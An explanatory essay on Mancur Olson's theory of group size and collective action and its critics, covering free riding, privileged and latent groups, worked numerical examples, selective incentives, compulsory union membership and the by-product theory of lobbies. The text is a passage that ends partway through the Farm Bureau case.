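# Group size and collective action: Olson's thesis and the critical-mass reply

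## Collective goods, and how groups were understood before 1965

Collective action is what people do together to get something they all want, such as a strike, a lobbying campaign or a treaty that limits pollution. Social scientists disagree about how a group's size affects its chances of success. The American economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that small groups often provide for their common interests unaided, while large ones fail to unless somebody compels their members or rewards them individually for taking part. From the 1970s the political scientists John Chamberlin and Russell Hardin replied that this is true only of some goods. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, extended the reply by arguing that a larger group can do better than a small one when a good costs the same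 however many people enjoy it, and some members want it much more than others or have much more to give. The question comes up for farmers who want a tariff, countries in an alliance and, lately, the few companies that lead in artificial intelligence.

A good deal of the dispute turns on what each side means by a good, a group and success.

### Exclusion and jointness of supply

Olson defines a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly keep from the other members of a group if any member consumes it. Exclusion may be physically possible but still infeasible because it would cost more than it is worth. The same good can be collective for one group and private for another. In Olson's example, tenants in the tall buildings along a parade route can all watch for nothing, while people on the ground have to buy a seat in the stands, so the parade is a collective good for the tenants and a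 private good for the ticket-holders.

By this definition, any goal that a group shares becomes a collective good for that group once somebody achieves it, even if it benefits no one else. A tariff is a collective good for the industry that wanted it, and repeal of the tariff would be one for the industry's customers. Pecorino (2025), in *Group size paradox*, says that political action in general supplies a public good (economists' usual name for a collective good) to the interest group, not to society at large.

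Jointness of supply is a separate property, the degree to which a good can serve more people without costing more or giving each of them less. Oliver and Marwell give a bridge as the classic case, since it costs the same however many people cross. Once the bridge gets crowded, though, either every driver crosses more slowly or somebody pays for another lane, which is one reason to treat jointness as a matter of degree. A good can have jointness without being a collective good, since a town can put a toll gate on a bridge and turn away drivers who do not pay.

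Border defence has both properties. The army cannot protect one household without protecting the one next door, and defending the border costs roughly the same however many people live behind it.

In a market with many small sellers, a higher price is a collective good for the sellers because they all get the same price, so none can enjoy a higher one unless the others do too. But buyers will take only so many units at that price, so every unit one firm sells is a unit another firm does not, and each newcomer takes sales from the rest. Olson calls goods of this kind exclusive, and calls a collective good inclusive if its benefit expands as the group does.

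Other writers draw finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight properties that appear in definitions of public goods, no two of them equivalent. Some concern exclusion, some concern whether one person's use leaves less for others, and one concerns whether an extra user costs the supplier anything. Combining the last two kinds under "jointness" does little harm to the argument about group size, since a supplier can usually make up for crowding by spending more.

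Oliver and Marwell argue that when a group pursues a political goal, the cost that affects whether anyone will lobby is the lobbyists' own, not the government's. A tax loophole that covers a thousand companies costs the treasury far more than a loophole for one company, but the lobbying may cost the same.

Olson knew about jointness and deliberately left it out of his definition of collective goods. In a footnote he says that at least one of his collective goods has no jointness, that few if any have it completely, and that most have a large measure of it. Oliver and Marwell later focused on this footnote because they thought he never worked out how jointness would affect his claim about group size.

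### Free riding

Free riding means enjoying a collective good while leaving its cost to others. For example, two neighbours live on an unlit lane, and either can put up a lamp at a cost of 6. Each lamp is worth 4 to each neighbour, or 8 to the pair, which is more than it costs. The table gives each neighbour's net gain, with the neighbour named on the left first.

| | Neighbour B puts up a lamp | Neighbour B does not |
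|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour A puts up a lamp** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Neighbour A does not** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B puts up a lamp, A gains 2 by putting one up too and 4 by doing nothing. If B does not, A loses 2 by putting one up and breaks even by doing nothing. A therefore does better by doing nothing in either case, and the same is true for B. If both do nothing, the lane stays dark and each misses the gain of 2 they would have had if both had put up lamps. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

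Strictly speaking, nobody free rides in the dark lane, because there is no lamp to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two outcomes of the same incentives: they can stop a group from producing a good at all, or leave a few members producing it while the rest benefit without contributing. If a lamp were worth 7 to each neighbour instead of 4, each would gain even by paying the full cost of one. Olson calls a group with such a member privileged.

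Not every free rider problem has the form shown in the table. One person among the millions who fund a police force may gain by not paying, but if there were no police, the same person might gain by joining a local patrol. Whether holding back is the better choice therefore depends on what others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem arises because the benefit depends mainly on what others give, a contribution probably costs the giver more than it returns, and one person's decision has little effect on anyone else's.

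Small sellers in a competitive market meet all of these conditions. Every firm wants a higher price, and its contribution is to cut output, since the price rises only if the industry sells less. But if only one firm cuts output, it sells fewer units at the same low price, so each firm would like the others to make the cut.

### The interest group, the organization and the contributors

In this literature, an interest group is everyone who would benefit from a given collective good. Oliver and Marwell include everyone in the relevant population who has a positive interest in the good, and they note that economists commonly use "group" this way while sociologists mostly mean something else. Members need not have met, and some may not know that they have an interest.

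Olson distinguishes the people who share an interest from the lobby they may or may not manage to set up, though in everyday speech "interest group" means the lobby. He describes an industry of many producers who would all gain from government help with their prices. To get it, somebody has to pay publicists, buy advertising and hire organizers to stage "spontaneous" meetings of distressed producers and get them writing to their congressmen. If there are 1,000 such producers, the interest group numbers 1,000, even if their organization, the trade association, has only 300 members and only 40 of those contribute money and time to the campaign.

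The claim that large groups fail is about the whole interest group, for example 1,000 firms. If contributions from 40 of them are enough to provide the good, the important question is whether those 40 can work together. Oliver and Marwell call the members whose contributions suffice the critical mass, and Hardin calls them the efficacious subgroup. Much of the later argument is about how large this subset has to be as the interest group grows.

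Who belongs to an interest group depends on the good it seeks. Firms in an industry are rivals when they want to raise the price by selling less, because each would like the others to leave the market. When the same firms want a tariff, they welcome as many allies as they can get. Likewise, a faction within a union is a separate interest group when it wants something the rest of the union does not.

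### What it means for a group to succeed

People who say that a group "succeeds" can mean that it gets at least some of the collective good, that it gets a large total amount, or that the total comes close to what would be best for the group as a whole.

The best amount of the good for the group is the amount at which one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the combined gains of all members. Olson writes this as dV<sub>g</sub>/dT = dC/dT, where T is the amount of the good, V<sub>g</sub> the gain to the whole group and C the cost. A member acting alone stops buying sooner because she weighs the cost only against her own share of the gain.

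An invented example shows how much the three meanings can differ. Suppose the first unit of a good is worth 10 to each member, the second 5, and the *k*th 10/*k*, and that a unit costs 7 however many people share it. One member will buy one unit, but nobody will buy a second, which would be worth only 5 to its buyer. For a group of four the best amount is five units, because the fifth is worth 2 to each member and 8 to all of them, while the sixth is worth less than 7 in total. For a group of forty the best amount is 57. Both groups get some of the good, and both get the same quantity, but that one unit is a fifth of the best amount for the group of four and 1/57 of the best amount for the group of forty.

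Olson describes a similar case in another footnote and dismisses it as logically possible but practically trivial. He expects the goods that large groups want to cost more than any one member's share of the benefit, so that nobody buys even the first unit. He acknowledges that this is a guess about the world, and it could be wrong for some goods. He also says that what matters most is whether the group gets any of the good, yet his summary combines the shortfall from the best amount with the chance of getting anything, and concludes that larger groups further their interests less. A reader can accept the shortfall and still doubt that a larger group ends up with a smaller total. Lower contributions per member do not imply a smaller total either, since there are more members.

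### The view that Olson attacked

Before 1965 many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would organize to serve it. Olson found this assumption in theories of labour unions, in Marxist accounts of class and above all in American political science, where the founding text was Arthur Bentley's *The Process of Government* (1908). Bentley held that every group has its interest, that politics consists of groups pressing on one another, and that the balance of those pressures determines what a government does. He regarded the individual's separate interest as a fiction. He also expected larger groups to have the advantage. In his example, heavy wagons are breaking up a town's roads. The few wagon owners care a great deal, while many of the far more numerous taxpayers do not know there is a controversy, yet Bentley thought the taxpayers were "bound to win" a rule requiring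 wider tyres.

He said little about how an interest turns into an organization. David Truman tried to explain this in *The Governmental Process*. As a society grows more specialized and technical change keeps upsetting people's expectations, people form associations to steady their dealings with one another. Truman thought the growth of associations "inescapable". Powerful lobbies did not worry him much. He reasoned that a manufacturer who wants a tariff is also a consumer and perhaps a churchgoer, and will balk if his own lobby asks for too much. If the lobby still went too far, the people it hurt would organize against it. Truman called these people a "potential group", and thought that fear of such groups kept lobbies' demands moderate.

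This summary of Bentley and Truman comes from an opponent, and Olson concedes that any single account of so many writers is somewhat unfair to them. His main objection is that even if all the members of a group are rational and self-interested, and would all be better off if the group reached its goal, it does not follow that any of them will work for it. The reason is the same one that keeps the lane dark. Bentley's followers could not easily reply that members act from altruism, because the economic groups in their theory pursued their own advantage, and it would be odd if the people in them did not.

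Olson also offers evidence, though its quality varies. He cites surveys showing that the average American did not belong to large voluntary associations. He argues that Truman's theory predicts a burst of association-building during the Industrial Revolution, when dislocation was at its worst, but the major British unions date from the calm years after 1850. This comparison is weak because, as he admits, British unions were illegal for part of the Industrial Revolution. His objection to the idea of potential groups is stronger. When no organization appears, a defender of the theory can always say that the harm was slight or that nobody had an interest, so it is hard to see what observation would count against it.

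Doubts about large groups go back at least to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he wrote that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand people can hardly do so. Two neighbours can easily learn each other's mind, and each sees that the project ends if he fails in his part. Neither can get the 4 in the table that tempted him to do nothing, because the meadow is drained only if both work. A thousand people have trouble agreeing on a plan and more trouble carrying it out, and each looks for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". Shirking is tempting because 999 people can drain a meadow about as well as 1,000. Hume's remedy was government, whose magistrates see that bridges and harbours get built.

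Olson quotes the passage and calls Hume's argument "somewhat different" from his own without saying how. Presumably he meant that Hume starts from people's habit of preferring what is near to what is remote, and treats both shirking and the difficulty of agreeing on a plan as obstacles. Olson's argument is meant to hold even for people who agree completely about the goal and how to reach it. The economist Vilfredo Pareto came closer to Olson's argument in 1916. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argued that if everyone but one person refrains from some harmful act, the community loses very little, and that person gains far more than he loses as a member of the community.

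Economists already used this kind of reasoning to explain taxes. Defence and law and order benefit everyone, whether or not they pay, and Olson points out that no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary dues, despite its citizens' patriotism. In Olson's view, economists had not extended this reasoning to private associations. A union or a farm lobby also wins benefits that it cannot withhold from people who never paid, but a lobby has no power to tax.

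## 1965: Olson's argument that larger groups do worse

Olson was sure that sufficiently small groups sometimes provide themselves with collective goods, but the free-rider argument against Bentley and Truman ignores group size and so implies that two neighbours should fail as surely as two million taxpayers. He used a short piece of algebra to work out when small groups will succeed.

### When one member will pay for everyone

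Olson's example is a group of property owners who lobby for a rebate on their property tax. If the rebate is T per dollar of assessed value and the group's property is assessed at S<sub>g</sub> in total, the group gains V<sub>g</sub> = S<sub>g</sub>T. An owner whose property is assessed at S<sub>i</sub> gains V<sub>i</sub> = S<sub>i</sub>T, which is a fraction F<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub>/V<sub>g</sub> of the group's gain. If all the properties have the same assessed value, F<sub>i</sub> is one divided by the number of owners.

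Obtaining the rebate costs C, which rises with T. Olson expects the first unit of a collective good to be expensive, partly because the group may have to set up an organization first and partly because many such goods can't be obtained in small amounts. Further units cost less apiece until the group's demands start to seem excessive and meet more resistance.

Suppose one owner thinks about paying for the whole campaign himself. His advantage is V<sub>i</sub> − C. It is largest at the point where a slightly bigger rebate would add as much to his cost as to his own gain, and his own gain is the fraction F<sub>i</sub> of the group's:

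F<sub>i</sub>(dV<sub>g</sub>/dT) = dC/dT

This condition settles how much he would buy if he bought any. Whether he would buy any depends on the totals. He comes out ahead if V<sub>i</sub> is greater than C, and dividing both sides by V<sub>g</sub> gives:

F<sub>i</sub> > C/V<sub>g</sub>

A group member will pay for a collective good alone if his share of the group's gain is worth more than the good costs.

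Suppose a good is worth 100 to a group and costs 15, so that C/V<sub>g</sub> is 0.15. In a group of five equal members, each gains 20, so any one of them could pay the full 15 and still be 5 better off. The largest equal group in which this holds has six members, who gain 16.7 each. In a group of ten equal members, each gains 10, so anyone who paid would lose 5, and nobody does. If one of the ten instead receives 30 per cent of the benefit, that member gains 30, pays 15 and is 15 better off, while the other nine share the remaining 70 without paying. Inequality can therefore make up for size, because the result depends on the largest share held by any one member.

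The example holds the group's gain at 100 whether five people share it or ten, which is a strong assumption. It fits a fixed sum of money that the members divide, but not the property owners. If five more owners with similar houses join a group of five, V<sub>g</sub> doubles, F<sub>i</sub> halves and each owner's gain stays the same. Esteban and Ray (2017) list six works whose authors object that Olson's claim about size depends on a benefit that members have to divide. Olson had seen this difficulty and dealt with it in a footnote discussed below.

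Olson also applied the model to firms that want a higher price. Here F<sub>i</sub> is a firm's share of the industry's sales, and a firm contributes by selling less. If production costs nothing and the firm expects no reaction from the others, it will cut output only if its share is at least as large as the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 1/4, taking 1 unit in 100 off the market raises the price by about 4 per cent. A firm that cut its sales from 50 units to 49 would then take in about 2 per cent more revenue. A firm that started with 25 would take in about the same as before, and one that started with 10 would lose more than 6 per cent. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, none would cut output unless the elasticity were 1/1000 or less.

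Economists had known since Augustin Cournot's work in the nineteenth century that a market with many sellers keeps prices down, and Olson presents Cournot's theory as a special case of his own. This was a good way to win over economists, but it also meant that his best-established case was one in which every seller takes customers from the others.

### Too little of the good, and the largest member pays

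Each member buys until his own fraction of the extra gain equals the extra cost. These fractions add up to one, but Olson points out that the members' separate purchases do not add up to the best amount for the group, because whatever one member buys, the others have too, and they buy that much less themselves.

Suppose three towns on a river want flood-warning stations, which cost 28 each. The first station is worth 100 to the towns together, and each additional station is worth 10 less than the one before. The largest town gets half the benefit, the middle town 30 per cent and the smallest 20 per cent.

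| | Stations it would buy if alone | Stations it buys | Cost to it | Benefit to it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest town** | 5 | 5 | 140 | 200 | 60 |
| **Middle town** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| **Smallest town** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The largest town stops at five because a sixth station would be worth only 25 to it. The other two towns buy none, because five is already more than either would have paid for. The best number for the three towns together is eight, since the eighth station is worth 30 to them in total and the ninth only 20.

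The largest town pays for everything and ends up with the smallest net gain. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he means no moral judgement by the word. Unequal groups, however, fall less far short of the best amount than equal ones. If the three towns were equal, each would get a third of the benefit and none would buy a third station, so they would have two stations instead of five.

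Members can reach the best amount by voluntary payments only if they split the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as its benefit. If the towns paid 14, 8.40 and 5.60 towards each station, all three would want eight. Under any other split, somebody's share of the cost is larger than his share of the benefit, and he stops paying before the group reaches the best amount. Olson gives farm tenancy as an example. A tenant who supplies the fertilizer and hands over half of the crop will not spend 10 on fertilizer that adds 16 to the harvest, because he keeps only 8. The landlord skimps on drains and buildings for the same reason.

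Proportional sharing is hard to arrange, though, because the members who now pay nothing may end up worse off. With eight stations and proportional shares, the middle town would net about 89 instead of 120, and the smallest about 59 instead of 80. The largest town would gain enough to compensate both, but someone would have to negotiate the compensation.

The model assumes that each member acts independently, so it leaves out negotiation. In a footnote, Olson argues that bargaining would lead to much the same result. He reasons that a large member can only threaten to buy less, which is hard to believe because doing so would hurt the large member more than the small one. This argument is doubtful because it counts the benefit the large member would lose but ignores the money it would save. If the largest town gave up its fifth station, it would lose a benefit of 30 but save 28, a net loss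 of 2, while the middle town would lose 18 and save nothing. The middle town would therefore have reason to take the threat seriously.

Olson was more hopeful about bargaining in *collective action* (2008), his entry for a dictionary of economics. If an industry has only two large firms, he wrote, they have an incentive to keep bargaining until they reach the best result for both. That is hard to reconcile with his 1965 book, where he says that even the smallest groups will ordinarily fall short of the best result.

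Olson's claim that the largest member pays for everything is also too strong, as the economist Richard Zeckhauser pointed out to him before the book came out. A town that has spent 140 on warning stations has less money left and is less willing to spend it. Its neighbours are better off because they got the stations for free, and may want to spend some of that gain on another one. The largest member then pays more than its share, but not the whole cost. Olson says in the dictionary entry that the disproportion tends to remain after this correction. He expected to find it in NATO and the United Nations, where the large countries would bear too much of the cost, and in metropolitan areas, where the central city would. He and Zeckhauser published the first test, on military alliances, in 1966.

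### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorts groups by whether any member would pay alone and, if none would, by whether members notice one another's contributions.

The five equal members in the first example are a privileged group, because at least one member, and in this case any of them, would gain from paying the full 15. Olson says only that there is a "presumption" that such a group will get its good. Each member nets 5 by paying but 20 if somebody else pays, so each has a reason to wait. Olson thinks they are unlikely to make the mistake of waiting forever. But waiting is a mistake only if everybody does it. A member who outwaits the others is 15 better off, so a privileged group may take a long time to act.

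The ten equal members are an intermediate group. Nobody will pay 15 alone for a benefit of 10, but if all ten share the cost, each pays 1.50 and nets 8.50. If one of them stops paying, the cost to each of the other nine rises to about 1.67. They notice and may stop paying too, in which case the one who dropped out has given up a benefit of 10 to save 1.50. If he foresees this he may keep paying, or he may gamble that the others will carry on without him. Olson compares the group to an industry with a few large firms, each of which has to guess what the others will do, and says that no general theory could predict the outcome. He is sure only that such a group needs some coordination, perhaps an unspoken understanding, because no member will act alone.

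When a thousand equal members share the same good, each pays 0.015. If one stops paying, the others' bills rise by a tenth of one per cent. Nobody notices or responds, so the member who stopped keeps his benefit and saves his dues. Every other member has the same reason to stop, so the good is never bought. Olson calls this a latent group because it has a power to act that it does not use. Only selective incentives, which reward or punish members individually, will get it to act.

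Some people say they pay their dues because if they stopped, everybody would. Olson replies that a small firm in a crowded market could reason the same way, and decide not to sell more because all its rivals would then sell more and the price would fall. Firms in such markets do not behave like that, because each knows the others will not notice what it has done.

One critic suggested that an existing organization could get around the problem by polling its members and providing the good only if nearly all of them pledged to pay. Olson answers that a single pledge would then almost never determine whether the good is provided, so nobody would have a reason to give one. If everyone had to pledge instead, each member could refuse until the others bribed him.

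The economist Jerome Rothenberg pointed out that whether members notice a missing contribution depends partly on what the group tells them, since an organization can publish a list of who has paid. Olson accepted this and defined noticeability by the information and arrangements that a group actually has. He added that, apart from improving information, he knew of no group that had done much to make individual contributions more visible. He concedes more here than he suggests, because if good records can turn a latent group into an intermediate one, the line between them is not a fixed number of members and may shift as records improve.

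Oliver and Marwell quote Russell Hardin's summary of Olson's conclusion, "large groups will fail; small groups may succeed". The first claim is stronger because Olson is certain that a latent group will fail without outside incentives, but thinks an intermediate group may or may not succeed.

### Newcomers as rivals or as allies

Olson next considers what happens when people want to join or leave a group. Firms raising a price want fewer members, while firms seeking a tariff want more. He argues that these two kinds of good also differ in how many members have to take part.

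A higher price is an exclusive good. Suppose ten firms with no production costs each sell 10 units at a price of 10, so that each takes in 100, and buyers would take only 80 units in total at a price of 13. If all ten firms cut their sales to 8 units, each takes in 104. If one firm keeps selling 10, the other nine have 70 units left to sell and take in about 101 each, while the holdout takes in 130. If the holdout expands to 20 units, the other nine take in about 87 each, less than the 100 they took in before the cut, and the agreement collapses.

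This is why Olson says that firms trying to keep a price up usually need every firm left in the market to take part. He allows one exception, for industries in which costs rise so steeply that no firm can expand much. A holdout there does some harm, like the firm that merely kept selling its 10 units, but it need not make the agreement fail.

Because every member must take part, each can hold out for a bigger share, much as a voter can under a unanimity rule. The firms also watch one another closely, because each needs the help of rivals it would rather see leave the market.

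A tariff is an inclusive good, so a firm that pays nothing towards the lobbying takes nothing from the firms that did pay, and the campaign can go ahead without it. More members may also mean a smaller bill for each. Olson says that even if each newcomer makes the good slightly worse for the others, the group will still welcome anyone whose dues cover the loss.

Some organizations pursue both kinds of good, and Olson expects them to be ambivalent about new members. His example is labour unions, which appeal to working-class solidarity when they want something from the government but limit the number of apprentices when they want higher wages in a particular trade. Social clubs can also have an exclusive good. If the "top 400" in society became the top 4,000, the new members would gain a social connection, but that connection would be worth less to the old members.

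Members of inclusive groups have little reason to drive anyone out or hold out for a larger share, so Olson thinks that they bargain less and that a model of people acting independently describes them reasonably well. He admits that the tools to work out how much bargaining to expect did not yet exist.

### Three handicaps and footnote 68

When Olson puts all this together, he finds that a larger group has three handicaps, which add up:

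- Each member gets a smaller fraction of the group's benefit, so anyone who acts for the group has a poorer reward, and the amount provided falls further short of the best amount.
- Any given handful of members also gets a smaller fraction between them, so it is less likely that a few people will find it worth their while to share the whole cost.
- Organizing costs more. Members have to find one another, bargain over who pays and perhaps hire staff, and they must do a certain minimum of this before they get any of the good at all.

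Only the cost of organizing does not depend on how the benefit is shared, so it would hold a large group back even if each member's gain stayed the same as others joined. However, Olson notes that although the total cost rises with group size, the cost per member may not. A group already organized for another purpose does not have to bear the cost again. Organizing a subset of the group may also be enough, although he expects a subset to be harder to find and bring together in a large group, and its members to keep pressing the others to share the cost.

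The other two handicaps depend on each member's fraction getting smaller while the good stays equally hard to afford. In footnote 68 Olson considers a case where this doesn't hold, in which a good is so cheap that any member of a very small group would gain by paying for all of it, and it costs no more after millions of people join.

In the running example, each of the first five members gains 20 from a good that costs 15. If a million more people join and gain 20 each, F<sub>i</sub> drops from a fifth to about a millionth, but V<sub>g</sub> rises from 100 to about 20 million, so C/V<sub>g</sub> drops just as fast. A member can still pay 15 to gain 20, so F<sub>i</sub> > C/V<sub>g</sub> still holds, and the group of a million is privileged by Olson's definition.

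Olson concedes that the group could get some of the good, but he calls such cases trivial and denies that the group would really be acting in its own interest. As in the earlier example of 40 people who bought one unit when 57 would have been best, the person who pays has no reason to buy more as others join. To get more, the members would have to form a large organization, and nobody would voluntarily pay for one. The group would have a tiny fraction of what it ought to have, even if the total benefit were a thousand or a million times the cost.

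Olson offers only one possible real case, in another footnote near the end of the book. People who work for a utopia may expect an infinite benefit from it. Even a minute share of that benefit, or a minute increase in the chance of getting it, could be worth more than a follower's contribution, which might make a fairly large group privileged. The example is odd because a utopia would be expensive, and its followers contribute because they expect so much from it. It doesn't show whether ordinary goods that cost the same for ten people as for ten thousand are rare, a question Chamberlin and Hardin took up in the 1970s.

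Olson could have avoided the difficulty by defining a "small" group as any group that manages to provide itself with some of the good, so that no large group could ever be an exception. He rejects this because it would make that part of his theory a tautology, which no evidence could refute. This was also his complaint about Truman's potential groups. He instead rests the claim on his guess that large groups want goods too expensive for any one member to buy.

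Olson rightly defines a latent group by whether each member's contribution is noticeable rather than by the number of members, but the book does not always keep to this definition. If no member's contribution is noticeable, it follows almost directly that self-interested members will not contribute, and observing latent groups is unlikely to show otherwise. Observation can, however, test whether groups with many members are in fact latent. Olson often writes "large or 'latent' groups" as if the two words meant the same thing, which makes it easy to miss that this part of the theory could be wrong.

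### What the evidence was worth

Most of the evidence for the advantage of small groups comes in a few pages at the start of the second chapter. Olson begins with meetings. Everyone would like a long meeting to end, but few will drop their own favourite topic to end it. Each person at a large meeting studies the issues less carefully than he would if the decision were his alone, because his effort will probably not change the outcome. Olson says this is one reason organizations hand work over to committees.

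Olson supports the point with research by John James, who counted the members of committees and other subgroups in public and private institutions. In one sample, from a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. James also found an average of 5.4 members in subcommittees of the United States Senate, 7.8 in those of the House of Representatives, 4.7 in the Oregon state government and 5.3 in the city government of Eugene, Oregon.

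These figures prove very little about Olson's theory. The bank's secretary told James that committees should be small when you want action and larger when you want to hear points of view. The bank therefore chose the size to suit the task, so the figures cannot show that small size caused the action. Both averages are also well inside the range that Olson calls small. Everybody in a committee of 14 knows who has done the work, so a comparison with an average of 6.5 has no bearing on latent groups. There is nothing to compare the legislative and city figures with. Olson acknowledges that James had not set out to test a theory of this kind.

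A. Paul Hare's experiment has the advantage that he chose the group sizes himself. He compared groups of five boys with groups of twelve and found that the groups of five generally performed better. But twelve is still a small group, and the groups of twelve may have done worse for reasons unrelated to free riding.

Partnerships and companies come closer to the mechanism in the model. Each partner gets a fixed percentage of the firm's earnings, so the more partners there are, the less each one keeps of what his own extra work earns. Olson suggests that this is one reason partnerships seldom last once they have many members. He grants that there are other reasons, including, as he mentions in a note, that each partner is often liable for the whole firm's losses.

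In a company with thousands of shareholders, any one of them who tried to remove bad managers would bear the cost and get a tiny part of the gain. Managers of such companies therefore do much as they like, while a handful of owners can keep theirs in check. Olson notes that most attempts to overthrow a management come from people who want to run the company themselves and would therefore gain privately. This evidence fits his reasoning better than James's does. Like the running example, though, it is limited because partners and shareholders divide the profits, so it supports the claim about size only for exclusive goods, where later critics hardly disputed it.

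Olson's historical evidence comes from the sociologist George Homans, who wrote that small groups have held together for many thousands of years, while every civilization except the modern Western one has collapsed. Olson finds this persuasive but rejects Homans's advice that large societies should copy the methods of small groups, because he thinks small groups succeed when their members have better incentives. Homans's comparison is unfair because it compares the survival of small groups as a type with the survival of particular civilizations, and many particular families and villages have disappeared too.

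The obvious evidence on latent groups is that many are unorganized. In the 1960s, migrant farm workers, white-collar workers, taxpayers and consumers in the United States shared urgent interests but, by Olson's account, had no organization to press them. His dictionary entry adds the unemployed, and says that in no major country do most consumers belong to an organization that works mainly for consumers. The theory predicts this, but a consumer usually loses only a little from any one tariff or price agreement, so it is hard to tell whether consumers stay unorganized because there are so many of them or because each has so little at stake. The theory also seems to predict that large unions, professional associations and farm organizations would not exist. They did, some with great influence in Washington, and Olson spent much of the rest of the book explaining how they kept their members.

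## 1965 onwards: selective incentives and the by-product theory

Olson argued that large organizations keep their members through selective incentives, which reward those who contribute or punish those who do not. A union, for example, can sell sickness insurance only to its members, and may be able to make an employer dismiss anyone who refuses to join.

### How large the incentive has to be

A selective incentive changes a member's decision only if it is worth more to him than his share of the cost of the collective good. In the earlier example, a thousand members share a bill of 15, so each owes 0.015. A gift that goes only to those who pay will persuade a self-interested member if it is worth 0.02, but not if it is worth 0.01. A fine of 0.02 for not paying works as well as a 0.02 gift. The value of the collective good does not affect his decision, because the group is latent.

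Selective incentives cost money to supply, so an organization that uses them to fund lobbying must offer a benefit worth more to each member than its cost plus the member's lobbying dues. Suppose an association can provide insurance at a cost of 40 per member, and the insurance is worth 50 to each. It can charge 48, spend 8 of that on lobbying and still leave every member 2 better off. If it wanted 12 per member for lobbying, it would have to charge 52, and nobody would join.

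Friendship and reputation can also be selective incentives, since members can snub somebody who shirks. Olson thinks this works only where people know one another. In a farming community, he says, the farmer who sells the most usually has the highest status, although he does more than his neighbours to lower the price they all get. A large group can still use social pressure if it is a federation of small ones. A national union, for example, gives its branches expert staff and a strike fund, and the branches use social pressure to keep their own members from shirking.

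### Compulsory union membership

American unions in the 1960s relied mostly on compulsion. By Olson's account, about 95 per cent of unionized workers were covered by arrangements that made it impossible or very hard to avoid membership. The best known were the closed shop, where an employer hires only union members, and the union shop, where new employees have to join. The carters of New York apparently had a closed shop in 1667. Olson thinks large unions need such rules because, during a strike, workers who stay on the job earn at least as much as before, while the strikers earn nothing.

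Compulsion cannot explain how the first unions began, since workers need a union before they can force anyone to join it. Olson points out that early unions appeared in building, printing and shoemaking, where workplaces were small, and reached steel mills and car factories much later. Once a small union existed, it could make membership compulsory and grow.

He also compares the timing of union growth with that of strikes for union recognition. Between 1897 and 1904, union membership rose from 447,000 to 2,072,000, and the yearly number of these strikes rose from 140 to 748. He calls this kind of evidence suggestive, which is fair, because employment was high in those years and a shortage of labour could have helped unions win both members and recognition.

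The votes on the union shop are stronger evidence. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed a union shop only if a majority of all eligible workers, not just of those who voted, approved it in a secret ballot. Its sponsors apparently expected workers to reject compulsory membership. In the first four months unions won all but four of 664 elections, with more than 90 per cent of the employees in favour. Over four years they won 97 per cent of the elections, and in 1951 Congress dropped the requirement. Yet a study of union branches from the same decade found that often fewer than 5 per cent of members came to meetings.

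Likewise, neither of the two neighbours on the unlit lane will put up a lamp alone, but both would vote for a rule that made each of them put one up, because each would then gain 2 instead of nothing. A worker who votes for the union shop and skips the meetings is equally consistent. The theory still has to explain why people vote, since a vote is itself a small contribution that almost never decides the result. Olson answers that people ignore costs below a certain threshold, and that the cost of voting usually falls below it. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the theory, and nobody can say in advance where the threshold lies.

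Olson concluded from this that enforcing "right-to-work" laws would bring the death of trade unions. These laws forbid employers and unions from making membership or dues a condition of a job. Several states had them in the 1960s but seldom enforced them.

Some evidence against this was already available. During the Second World War the government required union members to stay in their union until the next contract, but first gave them a period in which they could leave. Only a fraction of 1 per cent did. Olson compared this result to the 99 per cent of votes that totalitarian governments claim to win. He offered no evidence that fear explains why nearly all of the workers stayed, though some may have been afraid to leave.

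Later experience suggests that an open shop weakens unions without destroying them. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, estimated that unionization fell by about four percentage points within five years in five states that adopted such laws after 2011. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Janus v. AFSCME* that no government employee has to pay a union. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 33.9 per cent of government workers belonged to a union that year and 32.2 per cent did in 2024. This decline understates the effect of the ruling, because many government workers were already free not to pay, and because unions also lost the fees they had collected from non-members. Still, millions of workers kept paying dues they could have avoided.

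Olson could reply that unions also handle members' grievances and offer insurance, and that small branches can use social pressure. That explanation would fit his theory but contradict his claim that large unions need compulsion.

### Lobbying as a by-product

An organization that only lobbies has no lawful way to compel anyone to join and nothing to sell to individuals. Olson concluded that large lobbies must be by-products of organizations that do something else. Employers can require workers to join a union because it bargains over wages, and the union then spends part of the dues on lobbying in Washington. The by-product theory applies only to latent groups.

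The legal profession is the clearest case of compulsion, since many American states require every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar association. The American Medical Association relied more on services. In the middle of the twentieth century, a doctor accused of malpractice needed other doctors to testify for him. Members of the local medical society could count on their colleagues to do this, and those colleagues were much less willing to testify against them. A doctor on bad terms with the society could not count on their support, was more likely to face hostile testimony, and paid more for insurance. The association also published the leading medical journal. In a Michigan survey, 89 per cent of doctors received it, while fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature besides that journal and the state society's.

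Olson's most detailed case is the Farm Bureau, which the government created more or less by accident. Under a 1914 law, the federal government and the states shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only if the county's farmers first formed an association. These associations, called Farm Bureaus, soon formed a national federation that lobbied. Members got the agent's technical publications and had priority for his time.

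By 1921 the federation had 466,000 members. Critics then objected that the public was subsidizing a lobby, and an agreement limited what the agents could do for the federation. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, although the federation was lobbying more successfully than before. Olson takes this as evidence that farmers had joined for the agents' help rather than for the lobbying. But farm incomes also fell during those years, and some farmers may have been unable to afford the dues.

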